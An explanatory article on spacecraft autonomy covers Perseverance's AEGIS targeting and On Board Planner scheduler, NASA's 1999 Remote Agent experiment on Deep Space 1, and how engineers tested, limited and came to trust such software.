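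The idle-time argument is strong when AEGIS adds a few measurements to many that people chose, but weaker when the mission comes to rely on the software. On the way to Bright Angel, driving took up much of the time scientists could have used to choose targets. AEGIS supplied half of the laser record, so its preference for pale rock affects any statistics scientists draw from it. Its choices can also influence which targets scientists pick. Francis and Estlin explain that if AEGIS has already measured one of three rock types at a stop, the team may spend its time on the other two. This saves effort as long as the measured rock was typical of its type.

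Planners could reduce the bias cheaply by letting the rover fire blindly in one run out of ten. With the first-year figures from Curiosity, the share of shots that hit the preferred material would fall only to

0.9 × 93% + 0.1 × 24% ≈ 86%,

and scientists would gain a small sample that no profile had shaped. PIXL's maps already contain such a sample, because the instrument measures every point for ten seconds before its software decides where to stay longer.

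## Letting a rover reschedule its day

Until 5 October 2023, Perseverance began each activity at a time that operators on Earth had fixed, even if it had finished the previous one early. On that date, JPL handed the timing to the On Board Planner, software that rearranges the day's work during the day. JPL calls the whole system, including its tools on Earth, Simple Planner. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) reports that the rover's idle time has since fallen "significantly".

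### How margin becomes idle time

Operators can't predict exactly how long a rover activity will take. A self-driven route may need detours, and a motor that is colder than forecast takes longer to warm up. Under the old method, a master command sequence started each activity's own sequence at a set time. An activity that ran over could cancel the next one and everything that depended on it, and the operators then had to work out where the plan had failed. They therefore allotted each activity a generous amount of time, so that such failures happened in fewer than one plan in a hundred.

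*Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) describes the effects of this caution. In the Curiosity campaigns that JPL studied in 2016, activities finished more than 20 per cent early on average. The rover then stayed awake until the next start time.

Fixed start times are wasteful because each activity needs its own margin. Suppose five activities each usually take 30 minutes and each needs a margin of 10 (the figures are invented). A fixed schedule sets aside 50 minutes for margin. If each activity can start as soon as the last one ends, all five can share a single margin. Provided that their durations vary independently, roughly the same protection takes only

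√5 × 10 minutes ≈ 22 minutes.

Waiting also uses energy. Perseverance's nuclear generator supplies less power than the rover uses when awake, so the rover naps during the day to recharge its battery. Motors and many instruments need heating before use, and heating based on a pessimistic forecast runs for too long. Energy forecasts also include margins. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) describes one sol when Curiosity's operators dropped a mineralogy instrument activity and cut back weather measurements to keep the predicted battery charge above its limits.

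### What the ground sets and what the rover decides

| Operators on Earth set | The rover decides |
|---|---|
| The activities and the commands for each | When each activity starts |
| The priority of each activity | Whether a lower-priority activity still fits |
| The earliest and latest start times | Whether to delay an activity, or drop it if it is too late |
| Which activities depend on others | Whether those conditions hold |
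| The lowest battery charge allowed, during the plan and at its end | When to sleep and wake |
| Tables of how much heating each device needs | When heating starts and how long it lasts |
| Which activities are optional | Whether there is time and energy for them |

The scheduler cannot change the times of radio contacts, because those depend on the orbiters and the antennas on Earth. It also cannot move a motor or fire a laser directly. Like the old master sequence, it can only start sequences that people wrote. The program that handles sleep requests from the ground also handles the scheduler's, and checks that the rover won't sleep through a contact. Gaines explains that all the protections against human command errors, such as limits on temperature and power draw, remain in place beneath the scheduler.

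Most of these decisions are at level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the rover acts and then sends Earth a summary of each schedule, including the state of every activity. To find out why the rover chose a particular time, operators can run the scheduling code on Earth with the conditions recorded on Mars and trace each step.

### Placing activities one at a time

The scheduler takes the activities in order of priority. For each one, it begins with the start times operators allow and removes those that dependencies rule out. For example, a panorama of the rover's new surroundings has to wait until the drive is finished. The scheduler also projects battery charge, total power draw and other resources over the rest of the plan, and removes start times at which the activity would break a limit.

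The scheduler then has to fit in heating and a period when the rover is awake. The heating time depends on the temperature, which changes during the day, so moving an activity also changes how much energy it needs. To keep the calculation short, the scheduler divides the day into intervals of, say, 15 minutes, treats the temperature in each as constant and looks up the heating in a table. Activities that use the same part of the rover can share heating. If the heating and a suitable waking period fit, the scheduler accepts the activity and goes on to the next. It does not move or delete activities it has already placed.

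The software builds a new schedule when a plan begins, when the rover wakes, when an activity fails or the rover drops it, and when an activity ends well before or after its scheduled time. A timer also triggers a revision every hour while the rover is awake. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports 10,688 scheduling runs in 656 sols, or about 16 a sol. The number of runs per sol ranged from 5 to 55 in the flight data in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025). In the first year, a run took six seconds on average.

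A separate program, the plan controller, handles small deviations without a new schedule. It checks the rover's state about once a second. When the rover is idle, the controller can start a later activity early if that activity's conditions are met. If an activity isn't ready, the controller delays it, and drops it if the delay becomes too long. These checks use less processor time than rescheduling, which matters because about 90 programs share the processor. The scheduler takes precedence over AutoNav, so frequent rescheduling would delay the rover's driving. Engineers also limited how often the scheduler may run.

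### A drive that ends 40 minutes early

In a hypothetical half-day, operators allow two hours for a drive from 11:00, then 40 minutes each for a panorama and a laser measurement. The camera and the laser are on the rover's mast, which needs 20 minutes of heating. An orbiter passes overhead at 16:00. Scientists have also requested a 20-minute film of dust devils, marked as optional, but at 11:00 the scheduler predicts that the rover will have too little energy for it.

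The drive finishes at 12:20 instead of 13:00. The panorama and the measurement then take 30 minutes each.

| | Fixed sequence | On Board Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | 11:00–12:20 | 11:00–12:20 |
| Mast heating | 12:40–13:00 | 12:20–12:40 |
| Panorama | 13:00–13:30 | 12:40–13:10 |
| Laser measurement | 13:40–14:10 | 13:10–13:40 |
| Dust-devil film | Not included | 13:40–14:00 |
| Sleep begins | 14:20 | 14:00 |
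| Orbiter pass | 16:00 | 16:00 |

When the drive ends early, the scheduler makes a new schedule that starts the mast heating at once and moves the other activities forward. The battery now holds more charge than predicted, so the film fits at the end. When the panorama finishes 10 minutes early, the controller can bring the laser measurement forward without another scheduling run. The rover records the extra film and still goes to sleep 20 minutes sooner than under the fixed sequence. Without the film, it would have gained 40 minutes of sleep.

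Suppose a fault stops the drive at 11:20, and the operators have specified that the later work should be done only at the new location. The fixed sequence would keep the rover awake and heat the mast anyway. The On Board Planner drops the activities that depend on the drive, along with their heating, and lets the rover sleep.

Within two weeks of the software taking over, faults on sols 942 and 947 interrupted Perseverance's attempts to collect a rock sample. Verma and colleagues report that the software saved about 1,000 watt-hours each time, nearly 40 per cent of the battery's charge. The next three-sol plan had enough energy for a successful third attempt and a drive of more than 300 metres. They estimate that under the old method, the rover would have needed a sol to recharge, and returning to the same point after the second fault would have taken three more weekday planning cycles.

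The software can also delay an activity that isn't ready to start, rather than let it fail. Between sols 142 and 777, the old method failed eight times because a device was still too cold when the activity was scheduled to start. On sol 1250, the motors at the end of the rover's arm took nearly half an hour longer to warm up than expected from any model or earlier experience. The software waited until they were ready, and both the arm work and a later drive went ahead.

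### The cost of not backtracking

A scheduler that never reconsiders a placement can miss a plan that fits every activity. Suppose a one-hour panorama may start at noon or 13:00, and a one-hour atmospheric observation must start at noon. Both need the mast. The scheduler places the panorama first because it has higher priority, puts it at noon, and then has no room for the observation. A scheduler with backtracking would move the panorama to 13:00 and fit both.

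That search could take a very long time. With ten activities and 20 possible start times for each, placing them one by one means considering at most

10 × 20 = 200 start times.

In the worst case, a search that may revisit every choice has to consider

20¹⁰ ≈ 10 trillion combinations.

There are ways to shorten a backtracking search, but its running time is hard to guarantee on a processor that also runs the rest of the rover. Because the scheduler does not backtrack, Reich and Chien could show that every run ends and that the number of steps grows no faster than the cube of the number of activities. Engineers aimed for an estimated running time below 30 seconds.

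A long run would also leave less of the day to improve, because the software cannot rearrange activities due to start while it is still calculating. Engineers developed a way to shorten this frozen period by predicting each run's length, but decided the gain did not justify the extra code and testing.

Operators can often prevent the loss. In the example, they could give the observation a higher priority or keep the panorama from starting before 13:00. They can find such conflicts before uplink because the scheduling tool on Earth uses the same algorithm as the rover. But they cannot anticipate every conflict. If an early activity takes much more or less time than expected, the scheduler has to solve a different problem, and the priorities that worked on Earth may no longer be the best. Gaines and colleagues describe a prototype tool that simulated many possible durations to help choose priorities.

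When a rover schedules an activity poorly, it usually loses an observation. Scientists can request most observations again, so this is not a safety problem.

### Introducing it in stages

JPL began developing the system in 2016 and hoped to use it within 90 days of landing, but the rover started using it two and a half years later than hoped. The rover's operators had a version on Earth, called Copilot, from the start. *Ground-Based Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover* (Yelamanchili, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) describes it. By March 2021, Copilot was adding sleep and heating to each day's plan, while people still set the activity times (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021).

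Another tool, Crosscheck, helps operators understand the scheduler's choices. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020), by Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, argues that users who understand a schedule will know which constraints to change to get the schedule they want.

*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes the three trials in which the onboard software first controlled Perseverance, between May and July 2023. In the first, the software ran the rover for about 30 minutes with dummy activities that moved nothing. The second added sleep, waking, heating and radio contacts. In the third, the software controlled a full sol of real science and engineering work.

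More than 150 staff attended training sessions with over ten hours of material. In August the team rehearsed on days when they weren't running the real rover. They wrote a plan, ran it on the rover's twin on Earth and used the results to write the next one. For about the first six months of operations, a specialist in the new software joined the daily planning.

Scientists worried about losing control of their observations. The team told them that the software could move an activity only within the times they allowed and could not change its content. In the first phase, the team also limited the software to starting activities early or late and letting the rover sleep sooner, without changing the order of activities. The later phase, complete by May 2024, allowed the software to change the order and add optional activities.

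The team agreed in advance on the conditions for returning to fixed sequences. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) lists persistently long planning shifts and almost any odd heating behaviour among them. By March 2025 the team had not needed to return to fixed sequences for normal planning. It still uses them in safe mode and during software updates, so operators keep a simpler way to command the rover when something has gone wrong.

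### What surprised the operators

Experienced operators expected the software to save energy by grouping activities that needed heat or by keeping waking periods short, but it often did neither. Hazelrig and colleagues write that people were surprised by how "dumb" the system was. Trainers taught operators to expect nine out of ten activities to start as early as allowed, even when a later start would use less energy. Engineers then added a tool on Earth that narrows the allowed times to save energy. The rover's algorithm stayed simple, and its behaviour became easier to predict.

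Activities with little flexibility in their start times caused another problem. If heating took longer than expected, the start could slip past the latest time allowed, and the rover would drop an activity it could easily have done. When a heated activity has less than 15 minutes of flexibility, the planning tool now adds a helper activity that starts 20 minutes earlier to wake the rover and begin heating. This uses some of the energy the system was meant to save.

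Waldram counts 159 incident reports for the whole mission since the new system was introduced, 25 of them related to that system. Six of the 25 involved failed activities. More than half of those six came from flaws in the heating information prepared on Earth, where people still had to review the output of new scripts by hand. The onboard software contributed to two. In one it failed to schedule an activity, and in the other it rejected a plan that had arrived by an unusual route.

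The team also left several finished features switched off. One would have let the rover choose between a longer and a shorter version of an activity, and another would have paused activities during a relay pass. Their likely benefits seemed too small to justify the work of testing them and preparing operators to use them.

### Energy saved and energy used

Verma and colleagues estimate that in its first year the software saved about 10 per cent of the generator's output, mostly by running the computer and heaters for less time. The rover used about half of the saved energy to do more work or work faster. It had to discard the rest, which was more than twice the energy it spent on driving in the same period.

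The battery was often too full to store the energy the rover saved. Of 45 three-sol weekend plans, 35 ended with the battery more than 90 per cent charged. Letting the rover reschedule its own activities had removed much of the margin from the schedule, but the models on Earth still overestimated energy use, so operators planned less work than the rover could do.

Optional activities are one way around this. Operators don't count them in the energy forecast, and the rover runs them if it has enough power. In what Chien calls an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, 96 per cent of optional activities ran, adding about 7.7 per cent to the rover's other activities. That success rate suggests the forecasts were still too cautious, because operators could safely have planned many of these activities as ordinary work.

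Earlier starts and later cut-offs added nearly 800 metres of driving between October 2023 and September 2024. The rover drove between nine and ten kilometres in that time, so the gain was roughly 8 or 9 per cent. Operators also changed their habits to use the flexibility. On two sols they ended a drive by turning the rover so that the morning Sun would warm its motors and allow an earlier start the next day.

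The new software also helped SHERLOC, an instrument on the arm that looks for organic compounds and works best within a narrow temperature range. Fixed sequences often overheated it to ensure it reached the minimum temperature. The new software can heat it for less time on a warm day, and Gaines credits this shorter heating with better spectra.

### The 10 per cent gain in science productivity

On 28 October 2026, Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* reported a paper's finding that the software had raised Perseverance's science productivity by more than 10 per cent. The magazine's summary gives neither the measure of productivity nor the baseline. Productivity could mean completed activities, hours of observation or the number of sols needed for a campaign, and the software's effect could differ for each.

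The figure is plausible given JPL's earlier estimates, but they don't confirm it. The 10 per cent of generator output is the energy saved, and half of that energy went unused. The 7.7 per cent refers to optional activities, some of which operators might have included in a fixed plan anyway. Chien considers it more valuable that the rover needs fewer sols just to recharge and finishes its main science sooner, but neither estimate includes this effect.

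A comparison of the rover before and after October 2023 would also reflect other changes. Perseverance moved from the river delta to the steep crater rim, and its team loosened AutoNav's limits in 2024. A software update improved autonomous driving between September 2024 and December 2025, according to Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026). The generator's output falls every year, which would hide part of any gain. Chien (2026) reports in *Trusted AI on Mars* that the scheduling software had controlled more than 700 sols by December 2025, but a longer record does not separate its effect from those of the other changes.

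Verma and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to project what the rover would have done under the old method, because each sol's outcome changes the next plan. Engineers could still compare single sols fairly by simulating the same activities under both methods, using the actual durations and temperatures from Mars. The terrain and the scientists' requests would then be identical, but the comparison would miss any benefit that carried over to later sols.

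## Giving a spacecraft goals instead of commands: the Remote Agent experiment

Perseverance's scheduler can move or drop activities, but people choose them. Remote Agent, which NASA ran in May 1999 on Deep Space 1, a spacecraft launched the previous October, chose activities itself. Operators gave it a few goals, and it worked out the steps, issued the commands and made a new plan when something failed. That puts it at E4, the top of the European scale.

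Engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center and JPL began developing Remote Agent in 1995. By that October, a prototype had taken a simulated spacecraft into orbit around Saturn and replanned after a wide variety of failures, according to Pell, Sawyer and colleagues in *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*. That success won Remote Agent a place on Deep Space 1.

### From a goal to a photograph

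The goals stored for the flight were stated briefly. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) lists one hour a day of orbit determination (working out the spacecraft's position and path) and at most 12 hours of thrust from the ion engine. Deep Space 1 found its position by photographing asteroids. Neither goal specified an asteroid, a turn or a camera command, so four programs had to fill in these details.

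The mission manager kept the goals in a mission profile, a timetable that could in principle cover a whole mission. For each planning period, typically several days, the manager selected the goals, added a forecast of the spacecraft's state at the start, and passed both to the planner.

The planner's model of the spacecraft included the rule that orbit determination needs asteroid pictures, so the planner found a time for them and then queried the ordinary navigation software for targets. *Planning in Interplanetary Space* (Jónsson, Morris and colleagues, 2000) explains that the planner scheduled the most important asteroids first and rejected the rest when it ran out of time.

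Each picture also required the camera to be on and pointed at the asteroid throughout. If the spacecraft was facing another way, the planner added a turn, using the attitude control software's estimate of the turn's length. The engine could not thrust while the camera was taking pictures. Thrusting required the engine to be in standby immediately before and after, the spacecraft to hold one direction, and 2,416 watts to be available.

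Remote Agent's planner used flight rules like these to build the plan, whereas engineers on an ordinary mission use them to check a finished command sequence. The planner added one piece at a time and, unlike Perseverance's scheduler, backtracked when it reached a dead end. Jónsson and colleagues report that the search for one plan with 154 activities and states took 649 steps, of which about 415 were unavoidable. Each flight plan took 50 to 90 minutes to compute.

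The executive carried out the plan. It expanded an activity such as "take navigation images" into individual camera commands and checked that the camera stayed on while they ran. *Remote Agent Demonstration*, by Dorais, Kurien and Rajan, defines a goal as a state that the system must maintain for a specified time. If a camera turned on at 10:00 goes off at 10:05, a simple sequence does nothing more, but the executive would turn the camera on again.

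The fourth program, Livingstone, inferred the condition of each device by comparing the commands with sensor readings. The executive used this information to determine whether a command had worked.

### Plans with time ranges

The planner fixed what each activity involved but left its start and end times as ranges. Suppose a turn towards an asteroid takes between 15 and 25 minutes and may start from 10:00. The pictures then take 30 minutes and must be finished by 11:10 so that the engine can restart (the times are invented). The latest start for the pictures is

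11:10 − 30 minutes = 10:40,

and the latest safe start for the turn is 25 minutes before that, at 10:15. Any start between 10:00 and 10:15 works, so the planner doesn't have to choose one.

The turn starts at 10:00 and ends at 10:20, but the camera does not respond. Resetting it takes 12 minutes, so the executive starts the pictures at 10:32 and finishes at 11:02. A fixed sequence that allowed 25 minutes for the turn would send its first camera command at 10:25, before the camera was ready.

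If the reset took 25 minutes, the pictures could not start until 10:45, five minutes too late. The executive would then abandon the whole plan, put the spacecraft in a standby state and request a new plan, which could take up to an hour and a half to produce. Delays within the permitted range used up only spare time.

### Finding the part that failed

Livingstone's model listed the states each component could be in and the sensor readings each state should produce. Suppose the executive commands a camera's power switch to turn off, but a position sensor on the switch still reads "on" and a current sensor reads 0.3 amps. Livingstone then searches for component states that fit both readings.

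| Possible explanation | Position sensor should read | Current sensor should read | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off, both sensors working | Off | Zero | No |
| Switch off, position sensor stuck on | On | Zero | No |
| Switch still on, both sensors working | On | Above zero | Yes |
| Switch off, position sensor stuck on, current sensor broken | On | Anything | Yes |

Two explanations fit, and Livingstone picks the more likely. Suppose the switch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to respond, and each sensor has a 1 in 500 chance of being broken, independently of the other (these figures are also invented). The chance that both sensors are broken is

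1/500 × 1/500 = 1/250,000,

so a switch failure is 250 times as likely. Livingstone reports that the switch is still on. When the executive requests a remedy, Livingstone searches the same model for the cheapest action that should turn the switch off, which here is to repeat the command.

If the current sensor had read zero, a single broken position sensor would have explained the readings. The camera would already have been off, and the executive would have had nothing to repair.

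Livingstone's model used rough values such as "zero" and "above zero", so engineers could write it before they knew the hardware in detail. It also gave most components an "unknown" state consistent with any reading, which let Livingstone report a failure that nobody had foreseen.

Repairing one device can also disrupt another. On Deep Space 1, the mechanism that swiveled the engine and the one that turned the solar panels shared an electronics board, so resetting it to fix the engine would interrupt control of the panels. Livingstone therefore had to account for everything the current plan required. It recommended one action at a time and checked the result before recommending another.

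### Commanding by goals

Pell and colleagues describe a design in which the software has less freedom when operators supply more detail. If operators ask only for regular position measurements, the planner chooses the asteroids, times and turns. If they also specify a particular turn, the planner arranges everything else around it. They can instead send a complete plan made on Earth, or an ordinary timed sequence that bypasses the planner. The developers did not expect operators to rely on goals from the first day, so a mission could begin with sequences and hand more over to the software as its operators gained confidence.

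Operators could also define times relative to other events. If they scheduled the first goals for a week after launch and the launch was delayed, the goals would move with it without anyone having to rewrite the profile.

Commanding by goals made it harder for people to intervene. Operators who write a fixed sequence know roughly what the spacecraft should be doing at any minute, but they don't know this when the software makes flexible plans on board. A change to the steering settings might then arrive in the middle of a turn and make the plan fail. Pell and colleagues call this "a fundamental cultural change". Their main solution was to let new goals and information about devices take effect at the next plan. Operators who could not wait had to abort the current plan and lose the work in progress.

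Engineers could also overrule a diagnosis. If they saw signs that a data recorder was wearing out, they could declare it unusable for routine work and usable again for an important observation. If they declared a broken device healthy, the software would try to use it and diagnose the fault again, which would waste time but do no serious harm.

### Limits on its authority

Deep Space 1 flew only part of this design. Freed and colleagues write that Remote Agent was originally meant to control the spacecraft throughout the mission. In March 1997 the project replaced its planned flight software with software based on that of Mars Pathfinder, a lander then on its way to Mars. Remote Agent became an experiment of at most six days, in which it controlled the engine, the camera, the spacecraft's orientation and some power switches.

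A single command from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection could disable the Remote Agent completely. The manager program that could cut it off also carried all its messages to and from the other flight software. Nayak and colleagues report that the project allotted it 32 of the spacecraft's 128 megabytes of memory and up to 45 per cent of the processor's time. It needed that much processing only while the planner was running.

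Engineers set Remote Agent to react to faults slightly sooner than the ordinary fault protection. If Remote Agent did not solve a problem in time, fault protection would shut it down and handle the problem instead.

Two months before the flight, the project added two restrictions. Remote Agent was not allowed to switch off the camera, because engineers were worried about the effect on its temperature. It could also thrust for no more than about 12 hours, so that the probe would stay on course for an asteroid encounter in July. The team had prepared a six-day test that switched the camera off three times and thrust for about four days, so they replaced it with a two-day test. One of the new test's simulated faults was a camera switch stuck on, and the team kept that fault active throughout, which also prevented the software from switching the camera off.

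The team simulated all the failures in the tests by feeding Remote Agent false sensor readings, which it could not distinguish from real ones. The tests could show that it handled faults its developers had thought of, with symptoms they had written, but not how well the models matched real breakdowns.

### Two runs in one week

The project had set aside three weeks for the experiment, starting on 10 May 1999. On 6 May, before Remote Agent had run, a fault put the spacecraft into safe mode, and recovery took about a week. Managers then took back the third week to prepare for the asteroid encounter. With one week left, they cancelled a 12-hour rehearsal in which Remote Agent would have carried out a plan that was made on Earth and did not use the engine. Bernard and colleagues treat the cancellation as strong evidence that the project trusted the software, but the shortage of time explains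 it at least as well.

At 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on 17 May, telemetry confirmed that the two-day test had started. The planner soon departed from the path it had followed in a test on Earth the day before and backtracked far more often. This worried the team because the conditions were supposed to be nearly identical, but the planner still produced a valid plan. The team later found that the spacecraft's file of asteroid goals differed from the one on the test computer, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem.

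Bernard and colleagues present the episode as proof that the planner could handle late changes to its goals. They also admit that their discomfort was "a surprising mirror of the objections of the critics of autonomy". They could use their copy of the planner on Earth to predict what the one in flight would do only if both had the same inputs, and even the people who had built the software were alarmed when it behaved unexpectedly.

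When the simulated camera fault stopped the plan, the planner made a new one that left the camera on and accounted for the power it used. The spacecraft turned, cutting off communication with Earth, to photograph asteroids, and then started its engine.

Around 7 a.m. on 18 May, the team realised that Remote Agent had not stopped the engine as planned. A timing error had left two parts of the executive waiting for each other. The spacecraft was in no apparent danger, and the executive still accepted simple commands, which the team used to gather information. They then ended the test early, with about 70 per cent of its objectives met.

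JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) credits the software with providing "all the clues" to the error, but Jónsson and colleagues report that people found it within ten hours by studying telemetry and reading the source code. Livingstone could not have diagnosed it, because its models described the spacecraft's hardware, not Remote Agent's own programs.

Overnight, the team wrote a six-hour test to cover the remaining objectives and ran it on a test computer. The project accepted the new test but refused to send up a correction for the timing error, because nobody had tested the correction enough. The error seemed unlikely to recur during the six-hour test.

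The new test ran on Friday, 21 May, with three simulated faults. Remote Agent reset an electronics unit that appeared to have failed. It then correctly attributed a false reading to a broken sensor rather than to the device being measured. Finally, it detected a thruster valve stuck shut. Livingstone could not determine which of two valves had stuck, so it recommended a way of controlling the spacecraft that would work in either case.

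### A wrong record of the engine's state

When Remote Agent tried to start the engine during the six-hour test, a message containing an important reading was lost between the flight software and the manager program. Without the message, Remote Agent's record of the engine's state no longer matched its actual state. The team had not found the cause of the loss when it published its report in 2000.

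A missing reading can mislead this kind of diagnosis. In the switch example, suppose the position sensor reads "on" after a command to turn off, and the current reading never arrives. A stuck position sensor, at 1 in 500, is then twice as likely as a switch that failed to respond, so Livingstone would classify the camera as off, even if it was still on.

The mismatch did no harm on Deep Space 1. Nayak and colleagues explain that Remote Agent correctly stopped sending start-up commands when the engine's change of state went unconfirmed. The three simulated faults involved other devices, which is probably why the rest of the test could go ahead. The mismatch would have been more dangerous if Remote Agent had recorded a running engine as idle and planned turns or pictures accordingly. Its developers knew it was vulnerable to lost messages. Resending the readings at regular intervals would have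 solved the problem, but they considered that beyond the scope of the experiment.

The six-hour test met the remaining objectives, and the team reported 100 per cent success, meaning that each function on an agreed list, such as replanning after a failure, had worked in flight. This figure does not measure reliability. Remote Agent had run for 35 hours in total, with an unexpected software problem in each of its two runs.

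### Why few missions followed

In 2000, Remote Agent's developers had reason to expect successors. NASA planned to fly Livingstone on two experimental vehicles, the X-34 and X-37, and groups at several centres were building prototypes with Remote Agent, including one for a plant that would make propellant on Mars. Some years later, Freed and colleagues wrote that NASA generally did not fly such software and that Remote Agent was still one of the few exceptions.

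One obstacle was cost, which came to $8 million in total: $0.5 million for the prototype, $4.5 million while Remote Agent was part of the main flight software, and $3 million for the experiment. Remote Agent's developers expected later missions to save money by reusing its general programs. Bernard and colleagues say that missions could use those programs "as-is", but they also report that the team was already rewriting them in other programming languages. Rewritten programs need new testing, which reduces the saving.

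Writing the models and goals also required rare skills. Only one or two people on the team could write the mission profile, a task that Bernard and colleagues call a "black art". Jónsson and colleagues found that when the test scenario changed, the planner could fail to find a plan within its time and memory limits. Specialists had to tune its search by hand, which was slow and error-prone.

The Remote Agent team asked David Lehman, the project manager of Deep Space 1, what would persuade the manager of a future science mission to adopt Remote Agent. He replied in August 1997 with a list of sceptics' questions. How would it make the manager's life easier? Flight software was already hard to test, so wouldn't adding Remote Agent make it harder? Which part of a mission needed it?

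After the flight, the team answered the concern about testing by again pointing to the reuse of the general programs. They also argued that Remote Agent did not differ in kind from attitude control or fault protection, which already act on current conditions without waiting for Earth, and that engineers could predict its behaviour within certain bounds, as they did for those systems. But Lehman's concern about testing was justified, because the same report says that the team found it difficult to specify those bounds precisely, as no method yet existed for describing how Remote Agent would behave in new situations.

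The developers' answer about mission phases was also awkward for them. The planner was too slow for any phase that needed a new plan within minutes. It suited cruise, when it could prepare the next plan while the executive carried out the current one. But ordinary command sequences already work well in cruise, when most events are predictable. The executive and Livingstone were fast enough for critical manoeuvres, but managers have most to lose from untried software during those manoeuvres.

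The advocates' best evidence was the quick recovery after the first run. Developing, testing and approving a new sequence of complex activities usually takes several days, but Jónsson and colleagues say that with a planner, the team could develop a new test scenario in less than an hour. But the team spent much of the night running the six-hour test in real time, and a sequence written by hand would have needed the same check. A planner on Earth could also have saved the writing time, and the team needed a new test only because Remote Agent had stopped working.

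Livingstone's approach had a mixed record after the flight. James Kurien, one of Remote Agent's developers, later worked with it on other test systems and flight experiments. In *Intrinsic Hurdles in Applying Automated Diagnosis and Recovery to Spacecraft*, Kurien and Moreno (2010) write that its benefits in the field had not matched their expectations.

Missions could often get the benefit they wanted from simpler software. Pell and colleagues describe how engineers wrote one special sequence so that Cassini, which left for Saturn in 1997, could enter orbit without help from Earth. If the main engine shut down, the spacecraft would switch to its backup engine, restart the sequence and recalculate how much its speed still had to change. The software could not plan anything else, but it solved the most important problem. NASA later gave Mars rovers separate programs for steering, choosing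 rocks and scheduling, which engineers could test and limit one at a time.

Freed and colleagues blame the slow uptake partly on developers who expected managers to make large leaps of faith. They propose handing over authority in small steps, starting with the timing of actions, then their order, the choice of methods and finally the choice of goals. Perseverance's team took the first two steps with its scheduler in 2023 and 2024. Freed and colleagues warn that some of the steps needed to build trust may not lower costs or increase output, so a mission may have to pay for them before it sees a return.

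They also describe a case in which engineers had time to learn to trust such software. A program called 3T, which likewise combined a planner with an executive, controlled an experimental water recovery system at NASA's Johnson Space Center. It ran unattended for 6,684 hours of a 6,768-hour test. At first, the engineers insisted that someone stay with it overnight, but after three months they let it run alone. They could reach the pumps and valves whenever something broke, and they had months to watch the software work, while Deep Space 1's operators had a week.

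## Checking a plan or a planner before it takes control

Engineers could watch 3T run a water recovery system for months before they let it run unattended. Spacecraft teams have to settle most of their doubts before uplink, and the work involved depends on whether they are checking a plan or a planner. People can read a finished plan, simulate it and change it. A planner on the spacecraft generates its plans later, in situations that nobody has listed, so engineers have to judge the program itself.

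Remote Agent's team had to check a planner before it took control of Deep Space 1. Perseverance's engineers had an easier task in December 2025, when an AI model on Earth drafted routes for two of the rover's drives, because they could inspect both routes before sending them.

### How a planner can fail

A planner can fail to produce a plan in time or produce a wrong one. Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000), in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, explain that either failure could endanger Deep Space 1. Nobody could intervene between planning and execution, so the team had to test the planner extensively beforehand. A missing plan was less dangerous when Remote Agent first started, because the spacecraft could idle indefinitely while it waited for its first plan.

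To catch wrong plans, the testers wrote the spacecraft's requirements in formal logic, and a program checked every test plan against them. For example, any plan that includes taking a picture must keep the camera on while the spacecraft takes it. Spacecraft engineers reviewed the requirements in English. The program also checked each plan against the planner's own model of the spacecraft, which could reveal errors in the search software, but neither check could reveal a requirement that everyone had forgotten.

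Choosing the tests was harder. The testers described the planner's situation with 20 parameters, such as the start time, the camera's condition and the length of a turn, and chose two to ten values for each. Those values made about 30 billion combinations, some of which could never occur in flight. The team ran fewer than 300 planner tests for each software release.

### Testing values in pairs

The testers relied on the idea that one or two parameter values are enough to trigger most faults. They therefore chose tests in which every pair of values appeared at least once. With three parameters of two values each, there are eight combinations, but four tests cover all the pairs:

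| Test | Camera | Turn | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Short | Early |
| 2 | Off | Long | Late |
| 3 | Ready | Short | Late |
| 4 | Ready | Long | Early |

Test 4 reveals a fault that occurs only when the turn is long and the camera is ready. If the fault also requires a late start, none of the four tests can reveal it.

For Remote Agent's planner, this method produced 126 tests. Another 119 tests each changed a single value in a scenario known to work, which made it easier to trace a failure to its cause. Smith and colleagues report that the two sets together found 129 bugs, and that the single-value tests alone would have found 104 of them. The tests caught 88 per cent of the known bugs that led to wrong or missing plans, but only about half of the known bugs in the search software and the interfaces.

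The developers found one of the missed bugs by chance. It depended on the time needed to start the engine, the time until the next session of asteroid pictures, and the length of the turn to the first asteroid. Nayak and colleagues point out that an equation relating these three quantities would have identified the difficult cases. Testers who picked a few values for each quantity separately were unlikely to find them.

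Some of the chosen values were also wrong. The tests assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes, but real ones could take over an hour.

### Many cheap tests and few realistic ones

Deep Space 1's most realistic test computers used spare flight hardware and ran no faster than the spacecraft itself. Other teams needed them too, and on one of them, the Hotbench, Remote Agent's team managed only ten tests in four weeks. The team ran most of its tests on cheaper machines, as Bernard and colleagues describe:

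| Platform | Hardware | Top speed, compared with real time | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unix workstations | Ordinary computers, simulated spacecraft | 35 times | About 269 planner tests for each of six releases |
| Babybed | Similar processor to the spacecraft's, simulated spacecraft | 7 times | More than 300 for each of six releases |
| Papabed | Flight processor, official simulators | Same | 10, run once |
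| Hotbench | Flight processor, some spare flight hardware | Same | 10 for each of two releases |
| DS1 Testbed | Flight processor, some spare flight hardware | Same | 2 on the final release |

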